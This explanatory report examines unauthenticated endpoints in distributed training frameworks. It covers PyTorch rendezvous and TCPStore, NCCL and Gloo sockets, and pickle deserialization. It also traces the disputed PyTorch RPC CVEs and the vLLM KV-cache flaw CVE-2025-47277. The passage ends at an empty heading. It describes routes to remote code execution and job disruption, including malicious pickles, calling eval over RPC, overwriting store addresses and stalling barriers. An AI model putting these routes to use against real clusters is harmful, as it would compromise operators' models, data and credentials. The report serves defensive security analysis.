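# Unauthenticated RPC and Collective-Communication Endpoints in Distributed Training Frameworks

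## How the processes of a training job find and talk to each other

Distributed training spreads the work of training one machine-learning model over many processors, usually on several machines. Engineers use it because a large model takes too long to train on a single graphics processor (GPU) and often does not fit on one. They start one process per GPU, and these processes together form a training job. The processes exchange numbers and commands over a network for as long as the job runs. To do this, each process opens endpoints, which are network addresses and ports where it accepts connections. A process's peers are all the processes whose messages it accepts, including any that the operator did not intend.

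The frameworks and libraries that carry this traffic include PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow, Apache MXNet and NVIDIA's communication library NCCL. By default, none of them securely checks who is connecting, and some run whatever code a peer sends. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that the framework's distributed features accept connections from anywhere and omit any authorization protocol for performance reasons.

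### From launch to the first training step

To start a job on two machines with eight GPUs each, for example, the operator runs PyTorch's launcher, torchrun, on both. According to PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* (2026), this creates an agent on each machine, a process that starts and monitors the machine's workers, one per GPU, but does no training itself. Each of the sixteen workers needs a rank, a number from 0 to 15 that identifies it. The worker with rank 0 usually coordinates the start.

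Before they start any worker, the agents have to find each other in a step called the rendezvous. According to PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), this step gives each process a key-value store shared by all participants, its own rank, and the total number of processes. The store, usually a TCPStore in PyTorch, is a small table that one process keeps in memory and serves over the network. In the simplest set-up, the operator gives both machines the address and port of the machine that will run rank 0, and PyTorch passes these on in the variables MASTER_ADDR and MASTER_PORT. The agent on that machine opens the store, and the other agent connects to it.

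The rendezvous also makes machines that arrive early wait for others. PyTorch's *Rendezvous* (2021) describes this process for elastic jobs, in which the number of machines may change during the run. All machines block until a minimum number has arrived, then wait another 30 seconds for more to join. If the minimum is never reached, the attempt fails after ten minutes by default. A machine that arrives later has to wait. If the job has room for it, PyTorch stops all the workers, forms a new group that includes the new machine, and restarts them with new ranks.

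Once the agents agree on the ranks, they start the sixteen workers. Each worker connects to the store, writes its address there and reads the addresses of the others. The call that sets this up returns only when all sixteen have joined. The workers then connect to each other directly. In the PyTorch forum thread *Architecture of distributed Pytorch*, the developer Shen Li explained that workers need the master address for the rendezvous and that later communication does not go through it.

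The backend, the library that moves data between workers, determines which connections they open. PyTorch recommends NCCL for training on NVIDIA GPUs and Gloo for training on CPUs, and one job can use both. By default, Gloo connects every pair of ranks, which in this job makes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, but the operator can set it to open connections only when they are needed. NCCL runs its own start-up process and opens its own sockets.

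Then training begins. Every worker holds a full copy of the model, takes a different sixteenth of the current batch of examples and computes a gradient: one number per parameter, showing how the model's error on those examples changes with that parameter. The workers average their gradients and change the parameters accordingly. In the simplest form of the rule,

θ_new = θ − η × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g₁₅) / 16

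where θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and g₀ to g₁₅ for the gradients of the sixteen ranks. The sum comes from an all-reduce, an operation that takes a list of numbers from each rank and gives every rank the total. In PyTorch's own example with two ranks, rank 0 starts with [1, 2] and rank 1 with [3, 4], and both end with [4, 6]. The results are identical to the last bit, so each worker can update its own copy of the model and nobody has to send parameters around afterwards.

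The drawback is that each rank must wait for all the others. If one stops responding, the rest wait ten minutes by default under NCCL, or 30 minutes under the other backends, before the operation times out. An attacker who can stall a single worker can therefore stop all sixteen.

An all-reduce is a collective, an operation in which all ranks take part. Collectives suit jobs like this one, where every GPU does the same work on different data. Other jobs divide the work unevenly, for instance by placing different parts of a model on different machines. For these, a framework may offer remote procedure calls (RPC), which let one process run a function in another and get the result back. An older arrangement uses a parameter server, a process that stores the parameters and applies the updates that workers send. It is still used where the table of parameters is very large or the workers run at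 different speeds.

An attacker who joins an all-reduce can supply false numbers. These may ruin the model but do not by themselves run any code, whereas an accepted RPC lets the attacker choose what the receiving machine executes.

### What listens on the network, and for how long

How the processes in the example job find each other depends on the launcher's rendezvous option, which many operators never look at. PyTorch's launcher defaults to a "static" rendezvous, in which the operator numbers the machines by hand and the store listens on port 29500. For jobs on several machines, PyTorch recommends the c10d rendezvous, whose default port is 29400. The ports differ because the launcher already used 29500 for the job's own store, so PyTorch's code change *Revise distributed run script (#58159)* moved another rendezvous backend from 29500 to 29400.

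With c10d, the operator names a host. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.elastic.rendezvous.c10d_rendezvous_backend*, each machine compares its own hostname and IP address with that setting and opens the store if they match. After the rendezvous, the agent assigned rank 0 opens a second store, for the workers, on a port that the operating system picks.

In the PyTorch forum thread *Torchrun --rdzv-\* and --master\* options related questions*, a user asked for port 4444 and found the job listening on both 4444 and a random port such as 33073. In another thread, *Why does torchrun change localhost to host IP for master_addr?*, a user gave the address localhost:29500, which is normally reachable only from the same machine, but the workers received the machine's network address and a different port. Writing "localhost" on the command line therefore does not determine where the second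 store will be.

| Endpoint | Which process opens it | Port | How long it stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, with static rendezvous | Agent on rank 0's machine | 29500 by default | The whole job |
| Rendezvous store, with c10d | Agent on the host that the operator names | 29400 by default | The whole job |
| Workers' store, with c10d | Agent with rank 0 | The operating system picks it | The whole job |
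| Gloo sockets | Each worker that uses Gloo | The system picks them at run time | While the group of processes exists |
| NCCL sockets | Each worker that uses NCCL | The system picks them at run time | Some during start-up only, others until the job ends |

The rendezvous store stays open after the rendezvous is complete because the agents keep using it. In PyTorch's code as of April 2025, each agent writes a heartbeat to the store every five seconds, and the others drop an agent after about three missed heartbeats. The workers' store also stays available for the life of the application, so a three-week training run keeps these ports open for three weeks. The agent holds the store, not a worker. In a bug that PyTorch has fixed, a training script failed to open its own store because the agent was already listening on that port.

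The ports that the system picks are hard to firewall. A firewall that allows only ports 29400 and 29500 would break the job, because the workers must also connect to each other on ports that nobody knows in advance. The easy fix is to allow all traffic between the machines, but if the rule covers a whole cluster, other users' machines can connect too. The random port numbers offer little protection, because anyone who can connect to the machine can scan the whole range.

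The operator doesn't always choose which network a job uses. NCCL and Gloo look for a suitable interface automatically, and PyTorch provides settings to override them when they pick the wrong one. If a machine is connected to both a private training network and one that the rest of the company can reach, the operator may not notice a wrong pick as long as the job runs well.

### Authentication, authorization, encryption and integrity

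Discussions of these endpoints often run four protections together, although each stops a different attack.

By default, a PyTorch job starts without authentication, so it does not check the identity of the processes that join it. Machines use a job id to find the right group, but the id need not be secret, and the launcher sets it to "none" by default. PyTorch warns operators who run several jobs on one machine to give them different ports, because otherwise two jobs may merge into one. A process can therefore join the wrong job by accident, and an attacker could try to do so deliberately.

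Authorization checks what a peer is allowed to do after it has been authenticated, which limits the damage that peer can cause. A store with authorization might let each worker change only its own entry. A parameter server might accept updates from workers but reject a command to overwrite the whole model.

Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from copying the parameters, gradients or training examples that a training job sends over the network. Integrity protection reveals changes made to a message in transit, so an attacker can't replace a gradient or command undetected. TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections, provides both. Ordinary TLS proves only the server's identity, while mutual TLS also proves the client's. Without proof of the client's identity, an attacker can open an encrypted connection and send hostile commands through it.

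NCCL's optional protection provides some of the four without the others. NVIDIA's *Setup* describes a pre-shared key, a secret of at least 32 bytes that every process of the job receives beforehand. NCCL uses it to authenticate each TLS connection and to derive fresh encryption keys, so a process without the key cannot join. But all sixteen workers hold the same key, so NCCL cannot use it to tell rank 3 from rank 11, and the key does not limit what either may send. The protection also doesn't cover traffic that bypasses NCCL's TCP sockets, including RDMA, in which one machine writes directly into another's memory. On clusters with RDMA, gradients normally travel between machines this way.

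### Why reading a pickle can run code

Workers sometimes have to send settings, dictionaries or other Python objects as well as arrays of numbers. They usually convert these objects to bytes with pickle, Python's built-in format. A pickle is a sequence of instructions that the receiving process follows to rebuild the object. Many of these instructions just produce a number or a piece of text, but some make the process look up a function by name and call it with arguments supplied in the pickle.

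Python calls functions while reading a pickle because it needs them to rebuild some objects. A pickle stores a calendar date, for example, as a reference to Python's date class and the data for the year, month and day, and the reader calls the class to get the date back. Programmers can do the same for their own objects by writing a \_\_reduce\_\_ method, which returns a function and its arguments. Whoever writes the pickle chooses the function, and the format does not restrict the choice to harmless ones. The call happens during reading, before the receiving program has an object to inspect.

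Searching pickles for dangerous functions catches only the functions on the search list. Corgea's *Picklescan missing detection when calling pytorch function torch.utils.collect_env.run* reports that Picklescan, a tool that looks for malicious pickles in model files, missed one that called a helper function from PyTorch's own library.

The gradients in the example job travel as raw numbers, so an ordinary all-reduce does not use pickle. In an object collective, however, the sender pickles an object, packs the bytes into an array, and sends the other ranks the array's length and then the array itself. Each receiver unpickles what arrives. PyTorch's versions of these functions carry a warning to use them only with trusted data, and those in MindSpore, Huawei's framework, carry much the same warning.

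The c10d rendezvous also uses pickle. In the April 2025 code, the agents keep their shared list of participants in the store as a pickle, and every agent regularly reads it back. Anyone who can write to that store could therefore run code on both machines of the example job, even if the training script never sends an object.

PyTorch has a stricter reader, weights_only, which accepts a limited set of types and functions. With version 2.14 in September, PyTorch (2026) announced that object collectives now support it. This is an improvement, though the stricter reader has had flaws of its own. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one, rated 8.8 out of 10, in which a crafted model file could corrupt memory in that reader and potentially run code.

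### Three levels of attacker

How serious this is depends on where the attacker starts. An *outsider* can reach one of the job's ports and nothing more. On a shared cluster, the outsider could be another user's program or a compromised web service. Authentication is the protection that matters against outsiders.

An *on-path attacker* can read or alter the traffic between the machines, for example from a compromised switch. The attacker can copy the model without opening a connection. Encryption prevents the copying and integrity protection exposes changes, but only if both ends authenticate each other. Otherwise, the attacker can impersonate each end to the other.

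A *hostile member* is an attacker who already controls one process of the job, perhaps through a malicious software package in the training environment. This attacker holds whatever keys the job uses and, in the example job, a full copy of the model. TLS doesn't help here, so the remaining defenses are authorization, checks on message content, and formats that cannot carry code.

If an endpoint accepts connections from anyone and runs the code they send, an outsider can become a hostile member of the job with a single message, gaining the same access to data and credentials as the process that received it. A flaw that lets one worker run code on another may give a hostile member very little new access if the framework already lets workers do that by design. Whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability can therefore depend on which of these attackers the vendor had in mind.

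## PyTorch RPC and the rejected CVE-2024-5480

PyTorch handles remote procedure calls in a layer called torch.distributed.rpc. *PyTorch RPC* (Damania, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a basis for distributed deep learning, with remote calls optimized for tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold parameters and gradients. Engineers use it for parameter servers, models split across machines, and reinforcement learning. The layer becomes active only when a training script calls init_rpc, which the sixteen-worker job described earlier would never do. According to PyTorch's *Distributed RPC Framework* (2019), that call immediately makes the process ready to send and receive remote calls.

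In June 2024 the bug bounty platform huntr published CVE-2024-5480, a record of a vulnerability in PyTorch RPC, with the highest possible severity score. Huntr withdrew the record four months later, although PyTorch had not changed the behaviour it described.

### How a remote call runs

To make a call, a script gives rpc_sync the name of the destination process, a function and the function's arguments, then waits for the result. The rpc_async variant lets the caller keep working in the meantime, and the remote variant leaves the result on the destination machine and gives the caller only a reference to it. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.rpc.api* has separate paths for PyTorch's built-in operators, functions in TorchScript (a subset of Python that PyTorch can compile) and ordinary Python functions. The vulnerability records concern the last of these paths.

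On that path, the caller first creates a PythonUDF ("UDF" stands for "user-defined function"). As of version 2.6.0, PyTorch's *internal.py* defines this as an object with three fields: the function, its positional arguments and its keyword arguments. PyTorch pickles the object and sends the bytes. It sends tensors separately in a table, and the pickle holds only their positions in that table. The pickle holds the function's name and module rather than its code, and the receiver uses them to look up its own copy.

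The receiving process then does two things:

1. deserialize feeds the bytes to Python's standard pickle reader, without restrictions, and gets the PythonUDF back.
2. \_run_function calls the function in the PythonUDF with the arguments in the PythonUDF.

The receiver pickles the result and sends it back, and the caller unpickles it. If the function fails, the receiver sends an error message with a traceback, which lists the lines of code that led to the error.

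Between the two steps, PyTorch checks only whether it failed to find the function. The developers added this check for reliability. PyTorch's *don't crash callee when function does not exist on it* explains that the receiver used to crash when it lacked the requested function, while the caller waited 60 seconds for an answer. Neither step checks who sent the message or whether the training script was meant to offer that function.

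PyTorch RPC doesn't require programmers to register the functions that clients may call, as many RPC systems do, and its users rely on that freedom. In one of PyTorch's own examples, worker 0 has worker 1 run Python's built-in `min` function. PyTorch's shortcuts for calling methods on remote objects don't require registration either. The caller sends the method's name as a string, and the receiver looks it up on the object and calls it.

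### Two routes to code execution

An attacker can run code at either of the two steps. In the *unpickling route*, the code in a malicious pickle runs during `deserialize`, so the attack works regardless of what `_run_function` would do next.

The *function route* uses a pickle that is harmless to read. It contains a normal PythonUDF, but its function is one an attacker can put to any use, such as eval, which runs text as Python code. The attacker sends the hostile code as an argument to that function. Every Python installation has eval, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything on the receiver beforehand.

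PyTorch once unpickled an RPC request and called its function in a single step. *Split deserialize from _run_function in RPC internal.py (#34494)* separated the two, which leaves an obvious place to check the function. But a check there would come too late to stop a hostile pickle, which can run code while it is being unpickled. If PyTorch replaced pickle with a format that cannot carry code but still let callers name any function, callers could still use eval.

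Advice to operators has tended to overlook the unpickling route. *Remote Code Execution in Distributed RPC Framework* (2024), from Protect AI, the company that ran huntr, recommended an update and an allowlist that would limit callers to known, safe functions. Such a list closes the function route but not the unpickling route, unless the pickle reader itself enforces it. That is difficult because PyTorch's legitimate messages also make the reader call functions. Each tensor, remote reference and compiled module in a message arrives as an instruction to call one of PyTorch's helper functions.

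The public report behind CVE-2024-5480 demonstrates an attack through eval, and *Distributed RPC Framework RemoteModule has Deserialization RCE in pytorch/pytorch*, by HRP, Aftersnow and gxh, demonstrates one through unpickling. In the second attack, the researchers passed an object with custom pickling instructions to RemoteModule, a PyTorch feature that builds part of a neural network on another machine. The server ran an operating-system command while unpickling the object.

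### What an attacker needs

In both demonstrations, the attacker's process joined the job before attacking. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection* (2024) reproduces the set-up for CVE-2024-5480, a job with two processes. The master (rank 0) had started and was waiting for one worker, and the attacker's process took that place by calling init_rpc like any other worker. It needed the master's address and port, a rank and the size of the job, but no password or key.

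The vacant place made the demonstration easier than many real attacks would be. In a running job with a fixed number of processes, legitimate workers occupy all the places. An attacker would have to join before one of them during start-up, or take over a worker that has already joined. Protect AI's attack scenario assumes the second route, in which the attacker uses a compromised worker to run commands on the master and is therefore a hostile member rather than an outsider.

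An outsider could probably skip the joining step and send a call directly to a process's RPC endpoint. The functions `deserialize` and `_run_function` receive a message's contents but not the sender's identity, so they cannot reject a stranger. PyTorch also warns in its security policy that its distributed features run any workload they receive without checks. The attacker would have to write a program that follows the message format of TensorPipe, the open-source library that carries the calls, and find the right port. Access to the job's store would help with finding the port, since PyTorch builds the RPC agent on that store (*tensorpipe_agent.h*). Neither published report includes such an attack, so its feasibility is inferred from the code and the policy.

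According to PyTorch's *tensorpipe_agent.cpp*, TensorPipe listens by default on the address that the machine's hostname resolves to, and operators can choose another network interface with TP_SOCKET_IFNAME. On a laptop, only local programs may be able to reach the default address, but on a cluster other machines normally can, because the job would not work otherwise.

PyTorch RPC uses the master port for its store and sends RPC calls to TensorPipe's own endpoints. The original report on CVE-2024-5480 gave the impression that all the traffic goes through the master port, 29500 in its example. A firewall rule that blocks only port 29500 would keep an outsider from joining the job in the usual way, but it would leave TensorPipe's endpoints open.

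A successful attacker gets the privileges of the user running PyTorch, which is often root inside containers. The attacker's code runs inside the training process, so it can read the model's parameters from memory, open any training data the job can open, and use any cloud credentials the process holds. By default, TensorPipe handles requests in a pool of 16 threads alongside the training code, so training can continue while the attacker's code runs. `_run_function` prints a message only when a call fails, so a successful attack leaves no message from it in the log.

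Huntr's description of CVE-2024-5480 covers only attacks by a worker on the master, which is too narrow. Every process that has called init_rpc runs the same code and can both send and receive calls, so an attacker who controls the master can attack the workers in the same way. Callers also unpickle the replies they get, so a hostile process can attack any process that calls it. Calls can be chained, which makes it easy for an attacker to move from one machine to the next. In an example in PyTorch's documentation, worker 0 calls a function on worker 1 that in turn calls worker 2.

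### From bounty report to rejection

A researcher reported the behaviour to huntr on 12 April 2024 and received $1,500, according to Arghire's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*. Huntr is also a CVE numbering authority, so it can assign CVE numbers, write the records and withdraw them. It reserved CVE-2024-5480 on 29 May and published the record on 6 June.

The record's score of 10.0 is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage results. cvedb.faster.cz's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024) preserves the individual ratings, all of which are the most severe possible. The attack works over a network, has low complexity, and requires no privileges or user action. Its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high, and its effects extend beyond the vulnerable component.

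The rating for privileges is open to question because Protect AI's scenario starts with an attacker who already controls a worker. But counting that control as low privilege would still have produced a score of 9.9. Either way, the score could not settle the dispute over whether running code for a peer is a flaw at all in a framework built to do so.

Huntr's record also wrongly implied that PyTorch had fixed the problem in 2.2.2, because it gave the affected versions as "prior to 2.2.2". Protect AI and Arghire both included 2.2.2 among the affected versions. Someone probably mistook the last version the researcher had tested for the first fixed one.

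The error spread within days. On 10 June, Marco Benatto opened a Red Hat bug, *CVE-2024-5480 python-pytorch* (2024), which lists 2.2.2 as the fixed version. *PyTorch's torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory*, from the security company AhnLab, gives the correct affected versions but still promises a patch, telling users to move to "2.2.3 or 2.3.1". There was no version 2.2.3; the release list in OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) goes from 2.2.2 to 2.3.0. Version 2.3.1 did exist, but huntr later listed it as affected in another record of the same behaviour.

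Salvatore Bonaccorso of the Linux distribution Debian looked for the fix instead of copying the version number. In *Bug#1072969*, Bonaccorso (2024) told the maintainer of Debian's PyTorch package on 11 June 2024 that he had gone through the changes up to 2.2.2 and could not tell where the fix was. He suspected that 2.2.2 was still vulnerable and added the advice "do not trust CVE descriptions". The code of version 2.6.0, released well after 2.2.2, supports his suspicion. It still reads the message with the unrestricted pickle reader and calls whichever function the message names.

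Debian nevertheless closed the bug on 1 October 2024. Bonaccorso now called it a "non-issue", citing PyTorch's security policy and a discussion in which PyTorch's developers disputed the record. He said he hoped huntr would reject the record, and huntr did so the next day. The notice in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives no reason except that the numbering authority had rejected or withdrawn the number.

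Bonaccorso's two messages are consistent. In June he doubted that PyTorch had fixed anything, and in October he accepted that it had no intention of doing so. The researcher's demonstration was valid, and the same call would have worked the day after the rejection, though the word "rejected" can easily suggest that the demonstration was wrong.

### Two more records of the same behaviour

Within four weeks, on 29 October 2024, the same behaviour received a new identifier, CVE-2024-48063. The entry is based on the RemoteModule demonstration by HRP and colleagues and covers versions up to 2.4.1. According to the record, several parties dispute it because PyTorch intends distributed computing to work this way. OSV repeats that note but lists the problem as fixed in version 2.5.0.

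Huntr then published CVE-2024-7804 on 20 March 2025, more than seven months after reserving the number. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025), it described the missing security check when PyTorch deserializes a PythonUDF, in versions up to 2.3.1. GitHub reviewed the record the next day and rated it critical. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security included it in a warning on 23 March and listed 2.4.0 as the fixed version. Huntr rejected the number on 1 April without giving a reason. GitHub withdrew its advisory the next day, saying it described known functionality of PyTorch.

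| Record | Route | Published | Version wrongly listed as fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-5480 | Free choice of function | 6 June 2024 | 2.2.2 | Rejected on 2 October 2024 |
| CVE-2024-48063 | Unpickling, through RemoteModule | 29 October 2024 | 2.5.0 | Still published, marked as disputed |
| CVE-2024-7804 | Unpickling of a PythonUDF | 20 March 2025 | 2.4.0 | Rejected on 1 April 2025 |

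Version 2.6.0 came after all three supposed fixes, and its code still has both routes. An operator who upgraded in response to each of these records would have gained no protection.

The difference in outcomes probably has more to do with procedure than with the flaws. CVE-2024-48063 and CVE-2024-7804 both describe an attacker's pickle reaching the same unrestricted reader. Huntr issued two of the CVE numbers and could withdraw them itself. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* argues that the remaining record should be rejected, as CVE-2024-5480 was, and notes that Debian has contacted MITRE, which runs the CVE programme.

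### How distributors and scanners treated it

Debian distinguishes most explicitly between the behaviour and its status as a vulnerability. For CVE-2024-48063, it marks every PyTorch package it ships, up to and including 2.6.0, as vulnerable, but rates the problem "unimportant" and lists no fix. These labels are consistent if "vulnerable" means that the package contains the behaviour and "unimportant" means that Debian doesn't plan to change it.

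Red Hat's entries are less consistent. Its main bug for CVE-2024-5480 was still open in November 2025, thirteen months after the rejection, and still listed a fix in 2.2.2 that does not exist. Benatto (2024) had opened a linked bug, *CVE-2024-5480 python-torch*, on the same day as the main one for Fedora 40, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors. The maintainer, Tom Rix, closed the linked bug as "not a bug" on 20 October 2024 because Fedora built PyTorch without the distributed features, so the package had no RPC layer to attack. For CVE-2024-7804, Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804* gives the same explanation as GitHub, that the record describes known functionality.

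GitHub copied huntr's text for CVE-2024-5480 without reviewing it and labelled it critical, as CIRCL's *GHSA-7rxh-xq45-8wr4* (2024) shows. It reviewed and approved the advisory for huntr's other record, CVE-2024-7804, but withdrew it twelve days later. The human reviewers did not at first distinguish a documented feature from a defect.

Snyk, which sells a vulnerability scanner, revoked its advisory on CVE-2024-5480, commenting that this "was deemed not a vulnerability". In a separate entry for Debian's package, Snyk (2024) adopted the Debian security team's judgement that the advisory was irrelevant. Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* still rated CVE-2024-5480 10 out of 10 long after the rejection. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) had "withdrawn" in its title but still showed a score of 9.8 and a note that no solution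 was available yet. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) lists the same rejected record with a score of 2.6, or "low".

Rejected CVE numbers also still appear in notices about other vendors' products. In June 2025, nearly three months after huntr rejected CVE-2024-7804, the French government's computer emergency team listed it among dozens of vulnerabilities affecting VMware's Tanzu products.

In a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user reported that Black Duck, a commercial scanner, had flagged PyTorch 2.2.2 as a high security risk. The user, whose project worked with pre-trained models, upgraded to 2.4.1, but the warning remained. Black Duck was tracking the problem under its own identifier, BDSA-2024-3458, so the CVE's rejection had not removed the warning.

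PyTorch's maintainers replied that the distributed features are meant only for trusted environments and that the user could keep the package as it was. The user added a comment to the alert linking to the discussion and the security policy, and the team responsible for Black Duck removed the flag. PyTorch's behavior did not change. The user's upgrade had no benefit, but the project probably never called init_rpc, and if so it had no RPC endpoint to protect.

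A scanner that identifies packages by version gives the same warning to someone who runs a finished model on one machine and to someone whose RPC job accepts calls from a whole company network. Once the database entry disappears, neither gets a warning. The second user needs to know which jobs call init_rpc and who can reach them. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-48063* comes closest to addressing this. It says there is no patch because PyTorch considers the behaviour intended, and advises readers to look for RPC endpoints in their own systems and block access from untrusted networks.

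### RPC in current versions of PyTorch

The behaviour almost certainly remains in the current release. PyTorch (2026) published version 2.15 on 28 October, and the announcement's summary highlights a rewritten NCCL backend, faster decoding and wider hardware support, but no changes to RPC. In the RPC documentation, last updated in May 2026, PyTorch still tells users to pass any Python callable and gives the example with min. The TensorPipe options cover the number of threads, timeouts, the rendezvous address and GPU data placement, but there is no option to authenticate callers, encrypt traffic or limit the functions a peer may call. PyTorch 2.14 brought a stricter pickle reader to object collectives. Extending that reader to RPC arguments would not be enough to stop a peer from calling arbitrary functions, because PyTorch would also have to restrict which functions a call could name.

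PyTorch no longer actively develops its RPC layer. In an older edition of the documentation, *Distributed RPC Framework*, PyTorch promised to improve performance and error handling in future releases, but the current edition describes the programming interface as "stable and in maintenance mode". Support for GPU tensors, introduced in version 1.9, is still in beta, and several RPC features do not work with it.

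TensorPipe is in a weaker position, although it is still the default transport and the only one that comes with PyTorch. By January 2024, PyTorch had archived the library's public repository, making it read-only. A user who pointed this out in the forum thread *State of afairs for development w/ remote GPUs as of 2024* (2024) found no notice about whether anyone still supported the library or whether development had moved elsewhere. According to *pytorch / tensorpipe* on Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on software repositories, the last change was more than a year old as of mid-2024, and 58 issues were open.

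Maintenance mode means that existing scripts should keep working, but it also makes a built-in defence unlikely. Restricting which functions peers may call would break scripts that rely on unrestricted calls, and encrypting or authenticating the connections would require new work on a transport whose repository no longer accepts changes.

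## PyTorch's TCPStore and the vLLM flaw it led to

Few training jobs call init_rpc, but almost every PyTorch job with more than one process opens a TCPStore, the key-value table that the processes use to find each other. The store never runs code that a client sends. It still became part of a code-execution flaw, CVE-2025-47277, because vLLM, an open-source server for running language models, kept pickles in a TCPStore that was open to more networks than vLLM's developers intended.

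### What the store does

PyTorch uses the store to synchronize processes as well as for the rendezvous, according to *TCPStore.hpp*. Rank 0, or the launcher's agent on the same machine, normally runs the server in a background thread, and every process, including the one running the server, connects to it as a client. Each entry in the store has a name, called a key, and a value, which is a string of bytes. The server doesn't record whether those bytes represent an address, a number or a Python object.

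In version 2.6, PyTorch's *TCPStoreBackend.cpp* implements the main operations as follows:

- *Set* writes a value under a key, replacing any earlier value, and wakes the clients that were waiting for that key.
- *Get* returns the value.
- *Add* reads the value as a whole number, adds the client's number to it and returns the total.
- *Wait* holds the client until all the keys it named exist.
- *Delete* removes the entry.

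Other operations append to a value, replace it only if it matches an expected value, handle several keys at once, or count the keys.

To exchange addresses, worker 3 sets a key to its address, and worker 7 waits for that key and reads its value. Workers can also build a barrier, a point that none may pass until all have reached it. Wu's *Introduction to Libuv TCPStore Backend* reproduces the method PyTorch uses. In the sixteen-worker job, each worker adds 1 to a shared counter and reads the total. The worker that reads 16 sets a second key, and the others wait for that key before continuing.

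### What a stranger can read, overwrite or stall

The server's only check on a new client is that it must first send a particular 32-bit number. If the number is wrong, the server disconnects the client. The check stops programs that connect by mistake, such as a web browser, but an attacker can pass it because the number is the same for every job and anyone can read it in PyTorch's *TCPStoreBackend.hpp*. After that, the server accepts every operation on every key. It doesn't record which client wrote an entry, so it can't stop other clients from overwriting worker 3's address.

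Anyone who can reach the port can therefore read any value whose key they know. In PyTorch 2.6, a client could get the number of keys but not a list of their names. The names are usually easy to guess, however, because PyTorch and the applications built on it form them from patterns in public source code, often a fixed word followed by a rank and a counter.

Overwriting an entry can do more damage than reading it. Gloo is one of the backends that exchange worker addresses through the store. If an attacker replaces a worker's address before the other workers have read it, they will try to connect to an address the attacker chose.

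Counters are just as easy to change. A stranger who adds 1 to the barrier's counter makes it reach 16 when only fifteen workers have arrived, so they continue without the last one. If the stranger adds 100 before the barrier is complete, the counter never equals 16, so nobody sets the second key and all sixteen workers wait until the barrier times out. Deleting an address that a worker still needs has a similar effect.

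PyTorch has two versions of the TCPStore server, and the older one handles all requests on a single thread. It reads each message to the end before serving the next client, so a client that starts a message and never finishes it can probably block the store for the whole job. This can matter long after start-up because torchrun's agents keep their heartbeats in a store while the job runs.

### Where the server listens

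A program that opens a TCPStore gives it a host and a port, but the host only tells clients where to connect. PyTorch opens the server with the port alone, so it listens on every network interface. In many other network servers, the host is the bind address, which limits the server to one of the machine's interfaces.

PyTorch's instructions for starting a job are consistent with this. They say that every process except rank 0 needs MASTER_ADDR, the address of rank 0's machine. An operator could easily miss the implication that rank 0, which opens the port, doesn't use that address to decide where to listen.

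Suppose rank 0's machine has the address 10.0.0.5 on a private training network and 192.168.7.5 on the office network. The operator enters 10.0.0.5, and all the workers connect over the private network. Unless a firewall blocks it, a laptop on the office network can connect to the same store at 192.168.7.5. The job runs normally whether or not the store is exposed, so the operator has no reason to suspect that it is.

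Choosing localhost doesn't keep the store off the network. vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, warns that the store listens on all interfaces even when vLLM runs on a single machine. A developer testing a job on one computer may therefore unintentionally open a port to everyone on the network.

### CVE-2025-47277

When a language model reads a prompt, vLLM saves intermediate results, called the KV cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Some operators have one machine process the prompts and another write the answers, so the cache has to move between them. In vLLM's older engine, V0, a component called PyNcclPipe could send the cache from GPU to GPU through NCCL, using a TCPStore for the accompanying control messages.

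In vLLM, the sender pickled each control message and stored it in the TCPStore under a key made from the receiver's rank and a message number. The receiver fetched the value and unpickled it with Python's standard pickle module. The store did not authenticate clients, so anyone who could reach it over the network could write a malicious pickle to that key and run code in the receiving process.

vLLM explained in its advisory that it had meant to expose this interface only to a private network, which the operator would select with the option --kv-ip. The default was 127.0.0.1, the machine's address for talking to itself. But vLLM passed the setting to TCPStore as the host, so it determined where clients connected and had no effect on where the server listened. An operator who left the default in place, or carefully entered a private address, still had a port open on every interface.

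The attacker could be an outsider. In the advisory's demonstration, the attacker's process joined a vLLM group as its second member, but joining involves little more than connecting to the group's store and choosing a rank. Write access to the store was enough for this attack, whereas the attacker in the PyTorch RPC demonstration had to take a vacant place in the job.

The demonstration is good evidence for the unpickling but not for the binding problem. The researchers had set the receiver's address to 0.0.0.0, which by convention means every interface, so a server that followed the setting would have been just as exposed. PyTorch's code is better evidence for the binding problem, because it opens the server without using the host.

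Three parties reported the flaw independently. OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* (2025), published on 20 May 2025, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker can exploit it over the network without privileges or any action by a user. That score describes the attack fairly, but few installations were probably exposed. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277 vllm* (2025) rates the severity as medium and lists versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 as affected, but only where operators used PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine. V0 has been off by default since version 0.8.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry on a different vLLM flaw. In versions 0.8.0 to 0.8.4, therefore, operators were exposed only if they had both turned on V0 and chosen PyNcclPipe.

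PyTorch's developers also received a private report about the store. They replied that listening on every interface was intentional, based on PyTorch's trusted-network rule, which left the fix to vLLM. The CVE was issued for vLLM, whose developers have never disputed it, whereas PyTorch's developers disputed the records about RPC. PyTorch had warned that its distributed features accept connections from anywhere, but vLLM had offered operators a setting that was supposed to restrict them.

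### The pre-bound socket

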